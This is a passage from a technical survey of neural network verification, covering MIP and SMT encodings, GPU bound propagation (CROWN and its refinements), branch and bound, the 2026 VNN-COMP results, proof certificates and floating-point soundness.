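A MIP solver may do better with an objective even when the question is yes/no. On the collision networks, Bunel and colleagues compared MIPs with no objective, where any feasible solution was enough, with one that minimised the output and stopped as soon as it became negative. Only the MIP with an objective gave correct answers to all 500 queries. The others sometimes returned false counterexamples with an output of 0, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the large constants in the encoding. A solver accepts a 0/1 variable that is very slightly above 0, and multiplying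 this error by a large constant can give an inactive neuron a positive output.

Properties that combine many conditions with "and" and "or" suit SMT solvers, which accept such formulas directly. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. An input angle may lie in either of two ranges, and the network could violate the property by giving any of the four other advisories. A tool that accepts only lists of linear conditions would need eight queries, one for each combination. That is manageable, but a property with ten independent choices between two options would need 1,024.

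There are also ways to put such choices into a MIP. For example, the condition "p ≥ 0 or q ≥ 0" is the same as max(p, q) ≥ 0, and Bunel and colleagues calculate the maximum with two extra ReLUs:

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on q. The "or" in the property then becomes part of the network, and the solver may have to split on the new neurons. The properties in the comparisons above have little logical structure, so the advantage of SMT here follows from how the solvers work and not from measured times.

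The choice also depends on which bounds are available. The basic MIP encoding needs finite bounds for every unstable neuron, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang stress that tight bounds are crucial for solving it efficiently. A small box around an image usually provides such bounds with little computation. Reluplex can start without them, as in the small example Katz and colleagues use to explain the algorithm, where the values before activation are initially unbounded. An SMT approach is therefore possible when the input region is unbounded, although Reluplex also needs tight bounds to fix many phases without splitting.

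An SMT solver that learns clauses may be able to reuse them across related queries about one network. Suppose it learns that two neurons can't both be active for any counterexample within δ = 0.1 of an input. The same is true within δ = 0.05, because the larger box contains the smaller one. So when a binary search moves to a smaller δ, the solver can keep all its clauses, provided the set of bad outputs stays the same or shrinks. If δ grows, the solver has to check them again.

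A MIP solver can reuse neuron bounds under the same condition, but this may save little time. Tjeng and colleagues could reuse one set of bounds for all images, but calculating new bounds for the small region around each image made the total time per image about 16 times shorter. Learned clauses have a similar limitation. A clause learned in a large region remains valid in a smaller one inside it, but the solver may find a shorter and more useful clause if it starts again with tighter bounds.

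## Specialised branch and bound, and where the tools stand

Solving an LP for every case is slow on large networks, where a single LP can take seconds. The leading verifiers now rely mainly on bound propagation, which passes linear functions through the layers with the same matrix operations used to run or train a network, so a GPU can bound hundreds of cases at once. The bounds are often looser, so the solver may have to visit many more cases, but each takes far less time.

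In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off on three networks that classify small colour photographs. Both versions in the table use the BaBSR score to choose which neuron to split, and both have a time limit of one hour per query. The time per case is the average time divided by the average number of cases.

| Network | Bounds from | Seconds per query | Cases per query | Seconds per case | Timed out |
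|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (hard queries) | LPs | 2,875 | 1,843 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Base (hard queries) | propagation | 634 | 96,755 | 0.007 | 13% |
| Wide | LPs | 3,326 | 455 | 7.3 | 50% |
| Wide | propagation | 375 | 53,481 | 0.007 | 9% |
| Deep | LPs | 2,855 | 365 | 7.8 | 54% |
| Deep | propagation | 82 | 1,439 | 0.06 | 2% |

On the ACAS Xu networks, the method that spent the most time per case had solved the most queries. Here the method that spends less time per case does better, because it cuts that time by a factor of more than 100 and increases the number of cases by a smaller factor. Much of the gain comes from the GPU, which the LP version can't use. Another GPU method, based on Lagrangian decomposition, was about as fast on the hard queries for the base network but almost three times slower on the deep network.

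### Linear bound propagation

The basic method is called CROWN. For each unstable neuron, it keeps the sloping upper edge of the triangle relaxation but replaces the two lower edges with a single line through the origin:

α·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Every slope α in this range is valid, because α·z is never above max(0, z). An upper bound on the output y then takes four steps:

1. Write y as a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
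2. Replace each unstable neuron's h by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For stable neurons, use h = z or h = 0, which is exact.
3. Substitute z = Wh + b to get a linear function of the layer before, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Maximise this function over the input box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

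The method finds l and u for each hidden neuron in the same way, by treating that neuron as the output, and no step needs an LP solver.

In the worked example, this gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the LP. The slopes α have no effect there because both output weights are positive. They do matter in the toy network from *Learning to Split*, −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), whose true maximum on the square is 1. Both neurons again range over [−2, 2], so

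y ≤ −α·(2·x1) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = (1/2 − 2α)·x1 − x2/2 + 1

The maximum of the right-hand side over the square is |1/2 − 2α| + 3/2. This is 2 for α = 0 and 3 for α = 1, but only 1.5 for α = 1/4.

### Optimised slopes

CROWN sets the slopes by a quick rule. The refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best ones. If U(x, α) is the linear function that the four steps produce, the bound becomes

minimum over α in [0, 1] of (maximum over x in the box of U(x, α))

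The solver improves all the slopes together by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. It can stop at any time, since every choice of slopes gives a valid bound. Xu and colleagues estimate this approach is 10 to 100 times faster than solving an LP.

For fixed l and u, the best slopes give exactly the LP bound, a result that Xu and colleagues take from Salman and colleagues. In the toy network, the LP with triangles also gives 1.5. But α-CROWN can do better than an LP whose neuron bounds are fixed in advance, because the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers. The descent can therefore shrink the later triangles while it lowers the final bound. An LP solver can't treat l and u as variables, because the constraints would no longer be linear. In one example that Xu and colleagues plot, the LP bound is much tighter than CROWN's at first, but optimising the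 slopes soon gives a tighter bound than the LP. This improvement doesn't break the convex relaxation barrier, because Salman and colleagues had also used LPs to find the bounds of every hidden neuron.

### How a cheap search can get stuck

Xu and colleagues use these bounds in a branch-and-bound search. The solver takes up to n open cases, splits each on one neuron, bounds all 2n new cases in one batch and discards those the bounds settle. They used n = 400 for the base network and 200 for the other two.

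LPs guarantee that such a search ends once every phase is fixed, but bound propagation does not. When the solver makes a neuron active, propagation replaces the neuron with h = z but drops the condition z ≥ 0, and it still maximises over the whole box, including inputs where the neuron is inactive.

Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's output stays below 1.25. The initial bound of 1.5 is too loose to prove this, so the solver splits neuron 1, where z1 = 2·x1, and then neuron 2, where z2 = x1 − x2. The table shows the four leaves.

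| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Largest value on the whole square | True maximum in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −x1 − x2 | 2 | 1 |
| active | inactive | −2·x1 | 2 | 0 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three leaves stay open, and no neurons are left to split. In the first leaf, the value 2 comes from (−1, −1), where z1 is −2 and neuron 1 is not active. The result depends on the order of splits. If the solver had started with neuron 2, optimised slopes would have closed both cases at once.

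A solver can also choose contradictory phases that no input satisfies, and propagation won't detect the contradiction. Xu and colleagues prove that this makes branch and bound with these bounds incomplete, and that the method becomes complete if an LP detects every infeasible leaf. In the toy network, some inputs make both neurons active, so the LP also has to include the bad-output condition y ≥ 1.25 or maximise y.

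Their solver calls the LP only when the list of open cases reaches 12,000. If the LP closes a case, the solver also tries to close its parent, since that would remove all the cases below the parent.

### Multipliers for splits

The later method β-CROWN brings the split conditions into the propagation itself. Let g(x) be the current upper bound on y as a function of the input, and suppose the solver has made a neuron active, so that z ≥ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, adding β·z can't lower the value at any input that meets the condition. Therefore

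maximum of g over inputs with z ≥ 0 ≤ maximum of (g + β·z) over the whole box

For an inactive neuron, the solver subtracts β·z instead. The right-hand side is again easy to calculate, and the solver optimises β and the slopes together by gradient descent.

In the leaf where both neurons are active, setting β = 1/2 for neuron 1 turns the function into −x1 − x2 + (1/2)·(2·x1) = −x2, whose maximum is 1, so the leaf closes. With neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, subtracting half of z1 also leaves −x2. With neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, setting β = 1 leaves 0. The multipliers therefore give the exact maximum in every leaf.

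In a leaf where every phase is fixed, the problem is linear, and the best multipliers give the same bound as the LP. If no input belongs to the leaf, suitable multipliers push the bound down without limit. Gradient descent may stop before it finds them, but in principle the solver no longer needs an LP to be complete.

### Cuts, and a return of learned clauses

GCP-CROWN extends the same idea to cutting planes. Write a cut as p ≤ d, where p is a linear expression in the inputs, the neurons' values and the 0/1 phase variables. Since d − p is never negative for a true behaviour of the network, the solver can bound y by the maximum of

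y + γ·(d − p), with γ ≥ 0

In the original worked example, the single-neuron cuts are h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. With γ = 1 for both, the expression becomes h1 + h2 + (1 + x2 − h1) + (1 − x2 − h2) = 2. This lowers the bound from 3 to 2, so the query needs no split.

BICCOS, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list among that year's additions to α,β-CROWN, infers cuts from cases the search has already closed, without help from a MIP solver. Suppose a closed case had the neurons in a set A active and those in a set I inactive. No counterexample has all these phases, so every counterexample satisfies

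(sum of a over A) − (sum of a over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and |A| is the number of neurons in A. If the search closes the case "neuron 1 inactive" in the worked example, the cut is −a1 ≤ −1, so neuron 1 must be active.

When the phase variables are whole numbers, this cut is equivalent to the clause an SMT solver would learn. But the clause forces a phase only after the search has ruled out all its other literals, whereas the cut can tighten the relaxation while the phase variables are still fractional. Shorter cuts, like shorter clauses, exclude more phase combinations but take more work to prove valid.

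Clip-and-Verify, added the next year, discards parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the neuron bounds in the rest. The α,β-CROWN developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it can more than halve the time needed to verify the stability of neural controllers.

### The 2026 competition

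VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran each tool themselves on one of three rented machines of equal cost. One machine has 64 processor cores and no GPU. The other two each have a GPU, one with 8 cores and the other with 32. Ten of the 13 tools used the GPU machine with 32 cores.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A tool's points on each benchmark are scaled so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit, which is often short, such as 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu query and 20 seconds for a query about the sentence classifiers in safeNLP.

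| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
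| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries and Vibecheck 92%. The same three tools also came first, second and third in a smaller track of six benchmarks. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines most of the methods described so far, including optimised slopes, a MIP solver and branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, represents sets of possible values as zonotopes, which keep track of how neurons depend on shared sources of uncertainty. It splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ones.

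NeuralSAT came fourth because of penalties. It had 86 penalised answers on the safeNLP benchmark and 8 on SoundnessBench, a test with hidden counterexamples, and scored 0 on both. If it had timed out on those 94 queries instead, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third. Agate, an early prototype, came last because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN lost only 56 points out of a possible 2,400. It lost 17 of these on SoundnessBench through one wrong answer and 38.5 on a benchmark of small vision transformers. There ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool more than 111. The benchmark leaves out nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT may have a better method for these networks or it may have a bug, and the scores can't show which.

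The number of queries solved on individual benchmarks gives a better idea of what is still difficult.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 94 | 108 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |

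In 2017, Reluplex took hours to complete some ACAS Xu proofs. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 queries in the 2026 list in under 3 seconds. ReluSplitter rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove. Two tools still solved all of the ReluSplitter queries.

The certified-training benchmark uses networks trained in a way meant to make them easier to verify. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, was first run on 60,000 queries about these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It solved most of them, but 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Of the benchmark's 60 queries, 18 were deliberately chosen from those that timed out.

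The ranking is a limited guide to how well the tools perform in general. Developers know the benchmarks in advance and choose settings for them, although the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and several other teams also contributed benchmarks.

#### SMT and MIP inside the leading tools

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound, as in the year before. These tools still use the older methods. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses the MIP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN providing the tight constants the encoding needs. Bright can use a MIP solver for individual cases. NeuralSAT still runs an SMT-style search with clause learning, and uses Gurobi for its LPs. The scores are for whole tools,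 so they don't show how much of a tool's success comes from its MIP or SMT part.

NeuralSAT placed eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT third among seven ranked tools, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Marabou came third in 2024 on the machine without a GPU but did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so its absence from those rankings is not evidence of how strong it is.

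### SAT formulas as a benchmark

The sat_relu benchmark uses the hardness proof to create test cases. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas and translated each into a network, so the correct answer to every query is known in advance.

The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, as many as in the reduction of Sälzer and Lange. The largest networks can therefore have 700 ReLUs. The inputs range over [0, 1]. If every input is 0 or 1, the first output is at least 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so it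 is a satisfying assignment.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable queries proved (of 50) | Counterexamples found (of 50) | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

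ACT, NNV and n2v found every counterexample but together proved only one query unsatisfiable. A tool can find a counterexample with a lucky guess, but to prove a query unsatisfiable it must rule out every possible assignment.

The hardness result concerns the worst instances as they grow, so four perfect scores are consistent with it. Random formulas with at most 100 variables are small for a modern SAT solver, and those with few clauses per variable are usually easy. The scores do show that the tools avoid trying every assignment, which would be infeasible with 100 variables.

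SuperSimple's 31 proofs are suspicious because it never splits a neuron. As with the 11-ReLU network, relaxing each ReLU separately lets both outputs meet their targets when every input is 1/2, whatever the formula. A sound method that uses this relaxation without splitting should therefore be unable to prove any of these queries. Together with the 14 penalised answers, this suggests that the tool parsed the specification incorrectly and was right on the 31 queries by accident.

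### How many queries need no splitting

SuperSimple is still useful as a baseline on the other benchmarks. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it to find out how well simple methods work. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property. If that fails, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN on the whole query. If neither proves the property, it stops without an answer.

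SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, or 46%. The safeNLP benchmark accounts for more than half of the solved queries, and without it the share falls to 32%. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties, so case splitting is needed mostly for proofs.

These figures vary widely between benchmarks. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121, so the benchmark barely tests search. On the ACAS Xu networks, the counts were 54 and 139. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images, SuperSimple proved none, because the proposers had removed every query that CROWN could prove. An unfiltered sample would contain more queries that need no splitting.

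Not every query that SuperSimple fails to solve needs a split. SuperSimple may have run out of time or lacked support for part of the network, and tighter relaxations or cuts might settle some of the remaining queries at the root.

### Verifiers that complement each other

A tool can rank low on total score and still solve queries that no other tool can. In the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) looked for such tools among eight complete verifiers, using 79 image classifiers. Five of the verifiers run on CPUs, including Marabou, nnenum and the input-splitting method BaBSB, and three run on GPUs, including α,β-CROWN. The queries for each network covered 100 images, and every pixel could change by up to 0.012. König left all tools on their default settings, as a typical user would, and the experiments took about 16 years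 of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The table gives the results for networks that use only ReLUs, without max-pooling layers.

| Verifiers | Images | Queries | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on processors | handwritten digits | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| 5 on processors | colour photographs | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| 3 on GPUs | handwritten digits | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
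| 3 on GPUs | colour photographs | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

One very weak verifier is enough to make the last column small, so the large gaps between the last two columns don't prove that the tools complement each other. König therefore also uses two measures of what each tool adds to a group. The marginal contribution is the number of queries the group solves only with that tool. The Shapley value averages the tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the group.

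Suppose two verifiers solve 100 queries each, 90 of them the same. Together they solve 110, and each has a marginal contribution of 10. A verifier adds 100 queries if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. If the second verifier solved only the 90 shared queries, its marginal contribution would be 0 even though it solved 90 queries.

By these measures, König finds that the best verifiers strongly complement each other and that none consistently outperforms the others. Likewise, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other could not.

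The study's colour photograph results are biased towards counterexamples, as 2,262 of the 2,364 queries solved on GPUs were satisfiable. Its tools are also several years old, and in 2026 two tools between them led or shared the lead on all but one of the 24 benchmarks. But the tools still complemented each other somewhat in 2026. On the ACAS Xu variant for checking whether two networks behave alike, PyRAT proved 40 properties and Vibecheck 34, though Vibecheck was far ahead overall.

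König also points out that verifiers running on CPUs and GPUs are hard to compare. A GPU verifier usually occupies the whole device for one query, while a machine with 64 CPU cores can run 64 single-core verifiers at once. Someone with thousands of moderately easy queries may therefore get more answers in the same time from a tool that is slower on each query.

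## How far a solver's answer can be checked

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but it is harder to check an answer that no counterexample exists. If every such answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

This applies to the worst queries, but many others have short proofs. A proof's length also depends on which steps it may use. For the 40 copies of the worked example, a proof needs only 80 single-neuron cuts, while any proof that splits on ReLU phases and uses only triangle relaxations has far more than 80 leaves.

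### A proof at every leaf

A solver's split tree can serve as a proof if every leaf comes with evidence that its linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, which PICID uses to find its clauses, guarantees that such evidence exists. For inequalities, the evidence is a set of nonnegative multipliers. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives a plainly false statement.

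In the worked example, y equals 2·x1 when both neurons are active. A counterexample would then have to satisfy two inequalities:

- 2·x1 ≥ 2.5
- x1 ≤ 1

Multiplying the second inequality, x1 ≤ 1, by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2. Combining this with the first, 2·x1 ≥ 2.5, gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof. A checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

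The complete proof needs multipliers for all three leaves of the tree. They appear here in brackets.

| Leaf | Inequalities and multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 inactive | h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 (1), h1 ≤ 0 (1), h2 ≤ 2 (1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 active, z2 active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 (1), x1 ≤ 1 (2) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 active, z2 inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 (1), x1 ≤ 1 (1), x2 ≤ 1 (1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover every case, so each split needs one branch with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The bound h2 ≤ 2 isn't part of the query, so the proof includes it as a lemma, derived from z2 ≤ 2 and the definition of ReLU.

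### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou in 2022, when they knew of no other neural network verifier that could produce one. Marabou stores a query as equations plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so the proof for a leaf is a list with one multiplier per equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an expression that must equal 0 but has a negative maximum within the bounds. With both neurons active in the worked example, the expression is 2·x1 − y, and its maximum is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

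Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times during a search, and saving a proof for each step would take too much memory. So it keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one to justify the current lower bound and one for the upper bound. With n variables and m equations, this takes about 2·n·m numbers, however often the bounds change. Some deductions depend on the ReLU itself, such as concluding that z ≤ 5 because h ≤ 5. Marabou records these as lemmas, and the checker accepts only those that follow a fixed list of rules.

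The test set was four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries unsatisfiable, and its proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them took less time than solving, "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third of the solving time or about two thirds.

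The checker rejected the proofs of 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. Isac and colleagues then ran cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, on these leaves, and it proved each of them unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore been right that the leaves were unsatisfiable, even though its proofs were wrong. General SMT solvers do badly on whole ACAS Xu queries, but this result suggests they are useful for settling the few leaves where a faster solver's arithmetic is unreliable.

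These proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before proof production started, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% probably doesn't include the resulting slowdown. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

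The checker is itself a program that may contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The paper includes a formal proof that the query has no counterexample if the checker's core accepts the evidence of a contradiction. Users still have to make sure the query describes the right network and property.

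The other difficulty is the size of the proof. Marabou needs at least 305 equations to describe an ACAS Xu network, one for each hidden neuron and output. If every leaf stored a multiplier for each equation, a proof with 13,000 leaves would contain about 4 million numbers, roughly 300 times the number of weights in the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making these proofs smaller.

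### Certificates from MIP solvers and GPU tools

A MIP solver also finishes with a tree of LPs, so in principle it could provide multipliers for every leaf. It would still have to prove that each cut excludes no true behaviour of the network and that each presolve step doesn't change the answer. A single-neuron cut is easy to verify, since checking the cases a = 0 and a = 1 is enough. Cuts that a general solver derives from several constraints need a longer record.

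Tools based on bound propagation already calculate numbers that could serve as a certificate. Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound, even if the values aren't optimal, so a checker could take the values from a GPU search and repeat only the final calculation in exact arithmetic. In the toy network from the previous section, with both neurons active, β = 0.4 instead of the ideal 1/2 gives an upper bound of 1.2, which still proves that the output stays below 1.25.

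The certificate would also have to justify the lower and upper limits of every unstable neuron, since the triangles depend on them. With tens of thousands of cases per query, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, storing and checking the certificate could take longer than the search.

The 2026 competition didn't require proofs from any tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal and cite research on proof generation by the developers of Marabou and NeuralSAT.

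### Exact theorems and rounded numbers

The theorems about sound and complete verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. A 32-bit number has about 7 significant decimal digits and a 64-bit number about 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 leaves 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between a CPU and a GPU.

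Small errors matter most when a property holds or fails by a narrow margin. In the worked example, y reaches exactly 2. A solver whose upper bound came out as 1.9999999 would wrongly certify that y stays below 2, but the same error wouldn't affect the proof that y stays below 2.5. Rounding errors have led complete verifiers to certify false properties.

General SMT solvers avoid the problem by computing with exact fractions, which is slower because the numerators and denominators can become very long as the solver combines equations.

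Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. After a certain number of pivots, it puts its current values into the original equations and measures the error. If the error is too large, it rebuilds its current equations from the original ones by a short series of pivots, which accumulates less error than the long series it replaces. Katz and colleagues say this rebuilding increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

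MIP solvers accept small violations of their constraints, up to a limit called the feasibility tolerance. With u = 1,000, for example, a phase variable of 0.00001 instead of 0 lets an inactive neuron output 0.01. Such errors can cause false counterexamples, like those in the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, but running the network on these inputs would expose them. Discarding a true counterexample is more dangerous, because nobody can tell from the solver's answer that it happened. This can occur if rounding makes u slightly too small or makes a feasible case look infeasible.

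GPU tools often use lower precision because it is faster. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but only on CPUs. A standard way to achieve such soundness is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the exact one. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not apply to all of its 2026 answers.

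Even a proof found with exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because the deployed network rounds. Its output on a particular device could differ slightly from the exact function's and fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Proving the property with a margin much larger than the possible rounding error protects against this.

### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the question, because a query may have a counterexample under the relaxed conditions but none under the original ones. Suppose a bad output in the worked example were y ≥ 2.00005. No input reaches this value, but the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which would count as a counterexample with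 a tolerance of 0.0001. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be acceptable.

In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the results as follows:

| Input meets the specification | Output meets the specification | Points | Can show that another tool's proof is wrong |
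|---|---|---|---|
| exactly | exactly | full | yes |
| exactly | only within 10^−4 | full | no |
| not exactly | either | penalty | no |

Under this rule, the input (1, 0) in the example would still earn full points, although it isn't a true counterexample. But another tool that correctly proved the property could no longer lose points because of it.

The reference program also rounds, so the result in a borderline case may depend on how it carries out the calculation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the choice of software makes the results reproducible but doesn't define validity independently of the implementation. They call the rule a compromise.

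### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

The competition has no comparable check for proofs. If a tool reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the answer counts as correct. In 2023, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers held, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

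Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe this case and propose a test for such errors. They train small networks to misclassify particular inputs that attacks are unlikely to find, so they know in advance that a claim of robustness is false. They proceed in four steps:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and choose a nearby counterexample for half of them. The other half make it harder for developers to guess the right answers.
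2. Train the network to misclassify each chosen counterexample, but only by a narrow margin, since a larger one would make the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. Each training round uses the results of up to 300 recent attacks, because training against only the latest attack undoes earlier progress.
4. Run much stronger attacks on the finished network and remove every query where they find a counterexample.

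This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They lie very close to correctly classified inputs. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance was less than 0.001, while each input value could change by up to 0.5 in one network and 0.2 in the other.

In one test, four verifiers had up to 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT falsely certified robustness on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Marabou's 2023 version also did so on a network that uses the tanh activation function and on vision transformers. Marabou's 2024 version and PyRAT made no such errors. No verifier falsely certified robustness on the plain ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the test's hidden counterexamples.

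The pooling errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use, and not from rounding or case splits. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and it calculated wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared this code, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

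A tool can also pass this test by proving very little. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT certified 25% of the queries without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN certified 45% with neuron splitting, so PyRAT had fewer chances to make a mistake.

The competition uses its own version of the benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks, which use only ReLUs and standard linear layers. The competition counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together as penalties, so the one penalty for α,β-CROWN and the eight for NeuralSAT may not all be for false proofs. The count may also be too low, because the organisers haven't yet adopted known answers as the ground truth, and a false proof could still earn points if no tool finds the hidden counterexample.

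A solver can avoid most penalties without proving its answers, as SobolBox shows. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs near them, and reports that a property holds if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. In 2026, it reported that 204 properties held and received only two penalties. Most of these answers may well be correct, but they earned as many points as proofs would have. Requiring certificates would distinguish proofs from unproved answers, since sampling can't produce multipliers that rule out every input as a counterexample.
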